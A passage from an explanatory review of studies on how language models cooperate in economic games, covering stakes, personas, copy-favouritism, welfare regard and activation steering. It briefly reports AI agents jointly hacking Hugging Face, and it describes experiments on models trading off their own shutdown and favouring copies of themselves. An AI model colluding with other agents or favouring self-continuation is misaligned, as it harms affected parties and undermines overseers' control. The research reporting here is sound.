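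Overall cooperation levels are harder to compare across languages because of a flaw in the prompts, which Han and colleagues took unchanged from an earlier project. The Chinese and Arabic versions describe the outcomes as penalties but ask the player to maximise a reward. A player who therefore aimed for high numbers would face a prisoner's dilemma with the moves reversed. The supposedly cooperative option would earn 10 instead of 6 if the other player defected, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player cooperated. Some of the cooperation in these two languages could therefore be self-interest. The flaw doesn't explain the effect of scale, because the wording was the same at all ten scales and the effect also appeared in the other three languages.

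#### Cooperative and selfish personas

Every player in the study had a persona, so no condition shows how the models behave by default. Each rate in the table above is an average over players told to be cooperative and players told to be selfish. The next table shows the "cooperative" players' cooperation rate minus the "selfish" players' rate, in percentage points. A negative number means the "selfish" players cooperated more.

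| Model | Scales of 0.1 and below | Scales of 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when assigned a selfish persona than when assigned a cooperative one. Once some penalties exceeded 1, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative persona, as expected, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more under the selfish one.

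Because of the reversal, Claude's overall range of eight points greatly understates how much the scale affected it. Between scales of 0.1 and 0.25, its cooperation rate rose from about 26% to 47% with the cooperative persona and fell from about 50% to 27% with the selfish one. These changes almost cancelled out, so the average stayed near 37%.

Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Grok may have misread the persona because of the story. In an interrogation, "cooperative" could describe a suspect who helps the police by confessing, which is the defecting move. This is an inference, since nobody asked the models how they understood the word, but it fits Qwen's results well. Qwen cooperated with its partner 7% of the time as a cooperative player and 80% as a selfish one. It is less clear why Claude and Gemini would switch readings when the penalties rise above 1. A related model, Gemini 3.1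 Flash-Lite, followed the expected reading at every scale and had the smallest range of any model in the study, from 58 to 65%. Han and colleagues reported it separately because Google had labelled it a preview.

The story and personas probably affected how models responded to their opponents, as well as their average cooperation rates. In this study, Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate was 24 points higher after its opponent cooperated than after its opponent defected, compared with 63 points in Affonso's games. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since only the first adjusts for the player's own previous move. But in all five models, a player's own last move predicted its next one better than the opponent's last move did. Grok and Qwen players made the same choice in all ten rounds about 60% of the time, so changes in their averages often reflect a switch between constant defection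 and constant cooperation.

#### Could random choice explain the results?

People don't always choose the option they prefer, and they tend to make fewer mistakes when a mistake costs more. Economists often describe such noisy choice with the logit rule. If defecting gains g points on average at a payoff scale of 1, the probability of cooperating is

1/(1 + e^(sλg)),

where s is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. With a sensitivity of zero, the player picks at random and cooperates half the time. As sensitivity or scale grows, the player chooses the better option more reliably.

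In the interrogation game, defecting reduces a player's penalty by 2 points if the other cooperates and by 4 if the other defects. A player who considers both equally likely gains 3 points on average by defecting. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + e^0.3), or 43%, at a scale of 1 and 1/(1 + e^3), or 5%, at a scale of 10. A selfish but error-prone player can therefore violate scale invariance.

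Han and colleagues used the same rule in a simulated population whose members imitate more successful players. In the long run, the share who always defected was 27% at a scale of 0.01 and almost 100% at a scale of 100. Averaged over the five language models, the share of players whose moves most resembled constant defection fell instead, from 44% at the smallest scale to 28% at the largest. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok account for most of that decline. The comparison is also loose, because the simulation describes how strategies spread through imitation and the language models don't imitate anyone.

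Noisy choice could still make cooperation rise with the payoffs if a player prefers to cooperate, perhaps out of guilt or because it expects cooperating to raise its payoffs in later rounds. For such a player g is negative, and the probability of cooperating rises from 50% towards 100% as the scale increases. But with fixed preferences and expectations, a larger scale can never turn a player who usually defects into one who usually cooperates, so Grok's rise in English from 14 to 100% needs another explanation. Noisy choice doesn't explain Qwen's results either. Choices should be most random at the smallest scale, yet there Qwen cooperated about 93% of the time with the selfish persona and 3% with the cooperative one, and the gap narrowed as the payoffs grew.

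### Larger sums of money

Researchers have also tested models with amounts of money taken from experiments on people, who, unlike the models, could keep what they earned.

*Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024) repeated a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which Yamagishi and colleagues (2016) had found that 162 Japanese students cooperated less when more money was at stake. Each player received 100, 200 or 400 yen and could keep it or send it to the other player, who would get double. If both players sent their money, each ended up with twice the original amount. If only one did, the other ended up with three times the original amount. Players had a new partner in every game.

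| Model | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 52.7% | 59.6% | 63.7% |
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 8.4% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 56.9% | 60.4% | 64.7% |

None of these models, all now old, cooperated less when the amounts were larger. The order of the games may partly explain why ChatGPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini cooperated more for larger amounts. Each simulated student played for all three amounts in one conversation, and all three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, whichever amount came first. In the four orders the researchers used, the 100-yen game came last twice, and the 200-yen and 400-yen games came last once each. The 100-yen game also came first more often than the others, but the order alone would still lower its average if cooperation dropped more after the second game than after the first.

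ChatGPT-4.0's remaining cooperation disappeared when Polachek and colleagues called the options "Strategy A" and "Strategy B" instead of describing them as sending and keeping money. The model defected in all 1,189 valid answers.

The evidence on people is also mixed. Polachek and colleagues describe two television game shows in which contestants played a game similar to the prisoner's dilemma for large prizes. One study of the American show *Friend or Foe?* found that the size of the prize had no important effect on cooperation, while two studies of the British show *Golden Balls* found less cooperation when the prize was larger.

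#### Offers of up to 200,000 rupees

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models on dividing much larger sums. It compared them with villagers in Northeast India who had played the ultimatum game for between 20 and 20,000 rupees in an experiment by Andersen and colleagues (2011). The largest amount was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected fewer low offers, presumably because rejecting an offer meant giving up more money.

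The language models played as proposers for the same four amounts and for 200,000 rupees. The table shows the average share that the villagers and eight of the models offered to the responder. Polachek and colleagues call two of the models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the table calls them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to match the identifiers the researchers list.

| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
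|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 24.2% | 17.4% | 14.4% | 12.1% | – |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% | 44.3% | 42.6% | 41.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8% | 34.6% | 36.6% | 36.9% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.8% | 37.0% | 7.8% | 13.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 35.5% | 37.3% | 28.1% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
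| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The villagers' offers are low for the ultimatum game, where 40% is typical. Andersen and colleagues wanted to see how people respond to low offers, so their instructions explained that a responder who wanted money would accept any offer, and so the smallest offer would earn the proposer the most. The models' prompts included the same explanation. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly offered very little, while GPT-5 still offered nearly half.

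Only Gemini 1.5 Pro, like the villagers, offered a smaller share each time the stake rose. GPT-5's share fell as the stake rose to 20,000 rupees, but increased at 200,000. In a regression over all the amounts, a tenfold increase in the stake lowered the villagers' offers by about 5 percentage points, but lowered no model's offers by more than about 2 points. Some models' offers changed abruptly between neighbouring amounts. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 offered 37% of 200 rupees but 8% of 2,000.

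In the dictator game, the other player can't reject the offer, so a change in the share given can't be a response to what that player might do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave away exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees but exactly 20% of 2,000 rupees, in all 300 answers for each amount. GPT-5 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. If larger sums made these models less generous, their shares would not have returned to the original level at 200,000 rupees. The models seem to associate certain numbers with certain answers. Grok's cooperation similarly rose and fell between payoff scales.

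Adding one sentence to the ultimatum game prompt often changed offers more than a thousandfold increase in the stake. The prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated this request at the end, average offers rose by 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5 and 21 for Claude Opus 4.5, after accounting for the stake and the proposer's wealth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered 30% in every case when the request was repeated. Telling a model that it already owned 493 rupees lowered the offers of GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Kimi K1.5 by 9 to 15 points, although wealth had made no clear difference to the villagers' offers.

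When the stakes rose a thousandfold in real money, the share villagers offered fell from 24% to 12%. Fehr–Schmidt preferences with constant parameters predict the same share at every stake, so people violate scale invariance too. But the villagers' offers fell steadily, and the higher cost of rejecting an offer at larger stakes can explain why they fell. Most of the models' offers neither changed steadily nor moved in a direction that this cost can explain.

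### Grave consequences in a story

A story about a possible war may convey high stakes better than larger payoffs do, because it gives the model a reason to treat the decision as important. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 such stories for *GT-HARMBENCH* with the help of GPT-5.1, starting from a public database of AI risks. In one, the defence minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The story is a prisoner's dilemma because the minister does best by speeding up alone and worst by accepting limits alone, yet both states prefer mutual limits to an arms race.

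The basic version of each story contained no numerical payoffs. Cobben and colleagues had fifteen models advise each side what to do, then checked whether the two recommendations together led to the highest total payoff. They did in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, 57% of the stag hunts and 77% of the games of chicken.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
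| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the highest total payoff requires both sides to cooperate. In chicken, the total is often just as high when only one side gives way. The 77% that Cobben and colleagues describe as mutual cooperation therefore includes some outcomes in which only one side gave way.

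The high rate in chicken is not surprising, since even self-interested players do best to give way if they expect the other to defect. But they also do best to defect if they expect the other to give way. In a further test with six models, both sides refused to give way, causing a collision, in 6% of the games. When the prompt added messages or a binding contract, models that had learned from these that the other side would give way often recommended going ahead. Because both sides reasoned this way, collisions rose to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. The prospect of disaster was evidently not enough to make these models cautious when they expected the other side to give way.

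The stag hunt results are harder to explain. Claude Opus 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 98% in the prisoner's dilemmas to 70% in the stag hunts, and GPT-5.2's fell from 59% to 31%. A stag hunt has no temptation to exploit a cooperator, so if the payoffs are otherwise identical, a player who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma should be at least as willing to cooperate in a stag hunt. The stories and payoffs differed between the games, which may account for some of the drop. Not cooperating in a stag hunt is also a safe choice with a modest result, which a model trying to prevent a disaster may recommend.

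#### Adding numbers and removing the story

When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken that ended with the highest total payoff fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

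They then removed the stories and gave the models only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas. On average, the models chose the Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, 91% of the time. GPT-5.1 had assigned these same payoffs to the stories, so the formal incentives had not changed. Results from games without stories may therefore greatly underestimate how often a model would recommend cooperation in a realistic situation.

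This doesn't show that high stakes make models more cooperative. Removing the story also removes the moral issues, the identity of the players and any hint of what a responsible adviser would do. Cobben and colleagues kept only stories they judged high-stakes, so they had no comparable set of lower-stakes stories, such as two shops deciding whether to advertise. Those stories might produce just as much cooperation.

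The models' written reasoning suggests how the stories affect their choices. Cobben and colleagues had another model classify about 12,000 explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.2. Arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common in explanations that led to the best joint outcome than in the others, and arguments about AI safety were 10 points more common. Arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 points less common. Written reasoning may not reflect what determined a choice, but these differences are consistent with the drop in cooperation when the stories were removed and only the payoffs remained. The stories also often involve harm to people who aren't players. A model may recommend limits on autonomous weapons because they could kill civilians, while giving little weight to the rival state's payoff.

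## How much weight do models give to another player's payoff?

Economists infer preferences from choices. Suppose a player can take 5 points and leave the other player with nothing, or take 3 points and give the other player 3. A player who chooses the second option gives up 2 points so that the other gets 3, which makes sense if they value each of the other's points at least two thirds as much as their own. Researchers can vary how many points the player must give up, find where the player stops giving, and so estimate the weight the player puts on the other's payoff.

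The estimate is right only if the player has no other reason to give. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) discusses several instrumental reasons, where helping someone is a means to something else. A player may expect repayment or a better reputation. They may share the other player's goals, so that the other player's points also serve their own ends. They may also expect a similar player to choose as they do.

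One example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents cooperated in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances of completing a task to help the group, but this alone doesn't show that they valued the group's success for its own sake. The motive matters for predicting what they will do next. If an agent helps its copies only because they share its goals, it should stop once the goals diverge, whereas an agent that cares about its copies should keep helping even when their rewards conflict with its own.

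### Fehr–Schmidt estimates

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated envy and guilt parameters for Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, using much the same method as Ross and colleagues. Gemma played the ultimatum game in both roles with sums of 2 to 10 points, 100 times for each sum.

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.454 | 0.542 |
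| People, typical estimates | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

People usually dislike being behind more than being ahead, but Gemma's estimates show the reverse. Both estimates are unreliable, though. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, including very unequal ones. A responder who accepts 1 point out of 10 ends up eight points behind, which gives a utility of 1 − 8α, where α measures envy. Rejecting gives 0, so α can be at most 0.125 for a responder who accepts. Gemma's estimated α of 0.454 is therefore too high, and correcting it would make the reversal larger.

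The guilt estimate is uncertain too, because Gemma may have made high offers to avoid refusal. When Corazzini and colleagues gave the players male or female names, Gemma's average offers were between 46% and 48%, close to an equal split. A proposer who knew how Gemma responds would have expected no refusals, but nobody tested whether Gemma could predict its own responses.

### Allowing for mistakes

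A player who cares about others may still make a selfish-looking choice by mistake. Someone who looks only one round ahead, for example, may contribute little to a public good because they overlook what their partner will do in return. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, therefore estimated preferences and errors together. In their model, the value of an outcome is proportional to

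U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is the player's own earnings, Y is the partner's and E is an environmental score that the players' choices also affect. The weights m, q and e measure the importance of money, equality and the environment. The altruism share a divides the weight on money between the two players, so a = 0 means that only the player's own earnings count and a = 0.5 means that both players' earnings count equally.

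Five more parameters describe how choices depart from this formula. A player may discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, repeat its last move, choose at random, or favour better options only weakly, as in the logit rule. Abels and colleagues searched for the combinations of preferences and errors that made the observed choices most probable. If several combinations fit equally well, the estimates span a wide range.

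One study tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three two-player games: a public goods game, a game in which players pay to avert a shared loss, and a game in which they draw on a shared resource. Each game lasted one to five rounds. The partner followed a fixed rule, which the prompt disclosed, so the models didn't have to guess whether the partner would cooperate.

The same models also completed fifteen sets of one-off choices, most of which came from research on people. Some measured social value orientation, which psychologists use to place people on a scale from competitive to altruistic. In the usual version, a person chooses among several ways to divide points with a stranger. If K is the average amount they keep and G the average amount they give, their orientation is the angle whose tangent is

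(G − 50)/(K − 50).

An angle near 0° indicates that a player cares only about their own points, and 45° indicates that they weight both players' points equally. A negative angle means the player gives up points to leave the other with fewer. In Abels and colleagues' formula, a player with no concern for equality has an angle of 0° when a is 0 and 45° when a is 0.5.

#### Generous in one-off choices, selfish in games

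In the one-off choices, all three models weighted their own and the partner's earnings about equally, but in all three games their altruism share was close to zero. They also gave the environment less weight in the games. Limited planning doesn't explain the difference, because the fit allowed for it. Even in the last round, with no later rounds to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted.

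The weight on equality was close to zero in both settings, so the models' generosity in one-off choices looks more like a preference for a high combined total than a dislike of inequality. In Fehr–Schmidt terms, a player who weights both payoffs equally has a guilt of 0.5 and an envy of −0.5. The envy is negative because the player welcomes each extra point for the other player even when behind. Gemma-7B's near-equal offers and willingness to accept almost any offer would fit such a player fairly well. Studies that assume envy can't be negative would miss this preference.

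The formula may also understate altruism in games because it has no term for reciprocity. A model that refused to help only those partners who contributed nothing would appear less altruistic than it was. The near-zero figure describes how these models play by default, and one paragraph of instructions can change it. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas with different priorities. Averaged over the games, the altruism share was 0.05 for personas meant to care only about their own earnings and 0.93 for those meant to care only about the partner's.

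### Separating concern from self-interest

Perrault and Wilder designed an experiment to distinguish concern for another player's payoff from instrumental motives. They told each model that it was one of many instances in a "Persistent Task Environment", where it earned credits by completing tasks. Each instance paid 10 credits per round for computing and would shut down permanently if its balance fell below zero. Credits were worth about a dollar each, and the instance could spend them on whatever goals it preferred. They also told the model that there was no correct answer.

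The model then chose between two packages of work for itself and another instance. Four kinds of choice measured different sacrifices:

- **Credits.** One package paid the other instance 40 credits and the model nothing. The alternative paid only the model, and the researchers varied the amount until the model chose each package half the time. Dividing that amount by 40 gives the exchange rate. A model that is indifferent between 20 credits for itself and 40 for the other has an exchange rate of 0.5, and a model with a rate of 1 values both instances' credits equally.
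- **Its own shutdown.** The model had 9 credits and could earn 1 more, just enough to survive the round. Alternatively, it could earn nothing and shut down, while the other instance received 10,000 credits.
- **The other's shutdown.** The other instance had 9 credits. The model could let it earn the 1 credit it needed, or take 100 credits for itself and let the other shut down.
- **Preferred tasks.** Both packages paid each instance 10 credits, but the model could take on less of the work it preferred so that the other instance got more of that work.

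Giving away a pleasant task is better evidence of concern than giving away credits. Credits are useful for almost anything, so a model might give them to an instance that would spend them on shared goals, while a pleasant task is of little use for such goals. Perrault and Wilder first checked which tasks each model preferred. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to choose routine data annotation over tutoring, and Claude Fable 5.1 preferred a mixture of the two.

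#### Who the other instance is, and who is watching

The researchers described the other instance in seven ways. Two descriptions called it the model's own "continuation" or a "fork" of the model. These differed only in the name, and both specified the same weights (the numbers set by training) and the same context (all the text the model had seen so far). Two more gave the other instance a different history, with either the same weights or different ones. The remaining three described a model with different weights that pursued similar goals, had similar capabilities, or had mostly spent its spare resources playing video games.

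They also varied the circumstances. In the baseline condition, the other instance would never see the choice. In the public condition, any model the chooser met in future could see all choices. In the repeated-evaluation condition, the prompt described the task as a simulated evaluation used in training, in which each model's reward was its own credits averaged over many episodes.

Each comparison supports a different inference, as long as the change to the prompt affects only what the researchers intended.

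| Change | If choices change | If choices stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Choices become public | Reputation or expected repayment plays a part | Evidence against those motives |
| "Fork" becomes "continuation" | Concern depends on how close the other seems, since the two are equally useful | No conclusion |
| The other has different goals or habits | Concern, instrumental motives or both could be responsible | Evidence against instrumental motives |

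The repeated-evaluation condition tests whether a model gives to its copies because it expects them to choose as it does. Suppose every copy of a model chooses between keeping 20 credits and giving another copy 40. Each copy earns 20 per choice if they all keep and 40 if they all give, so a model that expects its copies to match its choice should give, even if it cares only about its own average payoff.

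#### GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3

In the baseline condition, GPT-5.6 Sol had an exchange rate of 1 with a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, and a lower rate with the others. It usually accepted its own shutdown to earn 10,000 credits for a continuation, but almost never did so for anyone else, even a fork. It also gave up preferred tasks for a continuation nearly half the time, more often than for anyone else.

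Since a fork and a continuation are equally useful, Perrault and Wilder attribute the difference to concern that depends on perceived closeness. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as if it wanted the highest total for itself and its continuation, and often let the continuation shut down in exchange for 100 credits. But a continuation may count as the model's own future, so valuing its credits may be closer to self-interest than to concern for someone else. Perrault and Wilder note that agents may not distinguish sharply between themselves and others.

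When choices were public, GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to other instances' credits and gave up preferred tasks more often. Concern for reputation or hope of repayment therefore explains part of its cooperation. The model was no more willing to shut down when choices were public, and no less willing to let others shut down.

GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, behaved similarly. It put some value on preventing any other player's shutdown, and about as much in private as in public, which suggests a basic level of concern. But it gave less closely related models more credits and preferred tasks when its choices were public than when they were private, which suggests it also had an instrumental motive.

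Both models cooperated much less in the repeated-evaluation condition, although giving to copies would have earned them more credits there. Perrault and Wilder conclude that neither model's cooperation came from expecting its copies to make the same choice. This condition's prompt may also have reduced cooperation by telling the models that their reward was their own credits. In the study by Pal and colleagues, the instruction to maximize points similarly reduced cooperation in several models.

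#### Claude Fable 5.1

In the baseline condition, Claude Fable 5.1 valued the credits of nearly every other instance as much as its own. It accepted its own shutdown to keep another instance running, refused 100 credits in exchange for letting the other be shut down, and nearly always took less varied tasks so that the other could have more variety. Making choices public changed little. Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation was mostly not instrumental.

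The main exception was the model that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. Fable may have given less weight to such a model, or it may have taken into account what the credits would be used for. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, because the other model's habits affect both.

In the repeated-evaluation condition, Fable valued the credits of its continuation or fork more than those of other models. Of the three models, only Fable showed signs of the reasoning about copies described above. It also became more willing to let copies shut down if this earned more credits in total.

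A player who always weighted both payoffs equally would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma even with a known defector, because the payoffs would total 5 (0 and 5) instead of 2 (1 and 1). But in Affonso's repeated games, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection. It may have retaliated to encourage cooperation later, or the two Claude models may differ. The setting may also matter, since the credit environment gives no sign that the other instance has behaved badly.

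#### How far the results extend

Perrault and Wilder warn that current models don't have stable dispositions of this kind, and that changing the task's framing or the suggested role can change behaviour dramatically. Changing the word "fork" to "continuation", for example, had a large effect. They present the results mainly to demonstrate a method for use on future models with more settled preferences.

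The artificial setting is another limitation. In the baseline condition, 19% of GLM 5.3's responses mentioned that the situation might be a test or simulation, compared with 4% of Fable's. Only 4 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 400 responses across all conditions did so. The true recognition rates are probably higher, since even when the prompt called the task an evaluation, fewer than half of any model's responses mentioned it.

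Reading the models' explanations would not have been a good substitute for the experiment. When choices became public, most of the change in GLM's behaviour came from responses that mentioned reputation or repayment. The summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often gave little or no sign of the motive, even where its behaviour clearly changed. (OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning.)

### Telling models how similar the other player is

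*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models cooperate because they expect the other player to make the same choice. Za and colleagues had found that models cooperated more when they inferred a match. Kundu and colleagues instead gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100% before a single prisoner's dilemma, with ten trials at each score.

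Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With one, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. These six reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, though its cooperation rose slowly with the score.

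#### The causal and evidential arguments

The models' written reasoning follows two arguments that philosophers have long debated. According to causal decision theory, a player should consider only the effects of their choice. That choice doesn't affect the other player's move, so defecting earns more whatever the other player does, even if that player is an exact copy. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason this way.

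According to evidential decision theory, a player should also consider what their choice indicates about the other player's. If two players nearly always choose alike, one player's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate too. Several models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move and calculated their expected points.

The result of that calculation depends on what the other player does when the moves aren't linked. In most of the models' calculations, the other player then defects. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game with a similarity of b, this means cooperating earns 3b points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when b is above one third. In a few calculations, the other player makes the opposite move instead. Cooperating still earns 3b, but defecting earns b + 5(1 − b), so cooperating is better only when b is above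 five sevenths, or about 71%.

Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a new kind of equilibrium, called a similarity equilibrium. Each player assumes that if they change strategy, each other player will make the same change with probability b. The players are in equilibrium if none of them expects to gain by changing. When b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, all players must choose the strategy that gives the best result if everyone uses it. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if b is at least two thirds. At lower values, a player would expect to gain by defecting some of the time.

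#### Self-interest behind the cooperation

A model that cooperates with its copies may put no weight on their payoffs. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasons given in the models' written reasoning. Maximizing one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model at every level of similarity, while maximizing the players' total payoff was mostly absent. The argument that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses.

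The models also responded to similarity scores that should have carried little information. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. When the researchers based the score on how two models had answered a set of test questions, the subject of the questions hardly mattered. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores based on random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Mentioning similarity may itself prompt cooperation, apart from what a model infers from the score.

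### Regard for another model's welfare

Points in a game are an abstract benefit. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, placed models in simulated workplaces with another AI agent that needed help. It defines welfare regard as considering, for another agent's own sake, whether an action will help or harm that agent. Whether AI systems have welfare is disputed, and the study measures only behaviour that looks like welfare regard.

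Claude Opus 4.8 showed such behaviour most often, in 38% of cases on average across seven settings. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 averaged between 27 and 32%. These averages combine very different acts. In one setting, the model manages a second agent that has received hostile comments on its code, and can comfort it while giving up almost nothing. In another, the model is using all of a shared computer's capacity to finish its own jobs before a deadline, and a second agent can't make progress unless the model pauses or cancels some of them.

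The ranking changed in the shared-computer setting, which is closer to an economic game. Grok was most willing to give up its place in the queue, followed by GPT-5.5, with Claude, Kimi and Gemini behind, but Grok almost never comforted another agent. Across settings, Claude offered relatively more comfort than practical help, while GPT-5.5 offered relatively more practical help. Claude ranked first overall, but that doesn't mean it gives the most weight to another agent's payoff when helping requires giving something up.

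Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 also offered comfort more often to agents they managed (43% of the time across the three models) than to struggling peers (14%). This may reflect a manager's duty to support its team rather than greater care for them.

#### Cost, distress and labels

Cassel and colleagues tested Claude in more detail. As genuine concern would predict, it helped more when the other agent expressed more distress and when helping cost less. In one test, Claude reviewed conversations between agents and could step in when one was abusing another. It always did so if fewer than three other conversations would go unreviewed as a result, and did so less often as that number rose. (This applies to three of the six conversations; cost made no difference in the others.)

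Claude also gave more to agents that appeared to be Claude. In a task where agents competed for supplies, it shared resources 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled "Opus 4.8", but only 15% of the time with Opus 4.8 labelled "GPT-5.5". Claude rated the two models' capabilities about equally, so it wasn't simply favoring the more capable partner. It may still have had instrumental reasons, such as expecting another Claude to have the same goals or be more trustworthy, though its explanations didn't mention trust. It usually said that it shared with agents labelled as Claude because sharing was efficient, and that it kept resources from other agents to focus on its task.

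Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to design experiments on 66 other models and found that it expressed more concern about larger ones (rank correlation 0.86). This could be a reasonable judgement about which systems are more likely to have welfare. But Claude and other models also expressed more concern when the user described the work as research on AI welfare, so their behaviour depends partly on how the prompt frames the work.

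Cassel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish why a model helps. It might dislike messages that sound distressed, treat other players with the helpfulness it learned to show users, or follow human norms of politeness.

### Changing a model's giving from the inside

Researchers can also study the cause of a choice by altering the model's internal activity while it is choosing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. In a dictator game with 100 units of money, the model gave away 46% on average, compared with about 28% for people. It gave 49% when the prompt described it as "a generous decision maker" and 22% when the prompt said "selfish" instead.

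Zhang and colleagues compared the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) under the generous and selfish prompts. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They selected 2,048 features that differed consistently between the two prompts, even when the wording or the amount of money changed.

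They then kept the generous prompt but replaced some of these features with their values from the selfish prompt. Replacing 328 features that were relatively more active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing a similar number that were more active in quick judgements, such as recognizing the sentiment of a sentence, lowered it by only 1 point. Replacing a random selection of the remaining features changed it by 0.6 points. Making the reverse substitution under the selfish prompt raised giving. The features therefore help cause the model to give.

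Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences into a single adjustment that they could add or subtract under a neutral prompt. Adding it moved dictator offers towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The adjustment also worked in games they hadn't used to find it. In the trust game, adding it raised the share of money the sender invested from 16% to 43%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 3%. Answers to three numerical puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment doesn't simply make the model produce larger numbers.

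This is evidence that the model uses some of the same internal features in several social decisions. It is weaker evidence that the features represent concern for the other player, because the researchers found them by telling the model to play a generous or a selfish character. In the ultimatum game, the adjustment raised the smallest offer that the model would accept as a responder, whereas a player who cared more about the proposer's payoff should be willing to accept less. This suggests a fairness norm of splitting equally, which would also explain the larger gifts.

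## What happens when the players' payoffs are unequal?

Most of the games described so far gave both players the same payoffs for the same choices. Payoffs in real dealings are rarely so equal. For example, a contract may be worth far more to the buyer than to the seller. A prisoner's dilemma is asymmetric if at least one of T, R, P and S differs between the players. It remains a dilemma as long as each player's own payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S.

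Unequal payoffs differ from unequal power, where one player has options or information that the others lack, even if everyone's points are calculated by the same formula. They also differ from a conflict over which equilibrium to play. In the battle of the sexes, for example, the two players' payoffs are symmetric, but each outcome on which they can coordinate favours one of them.

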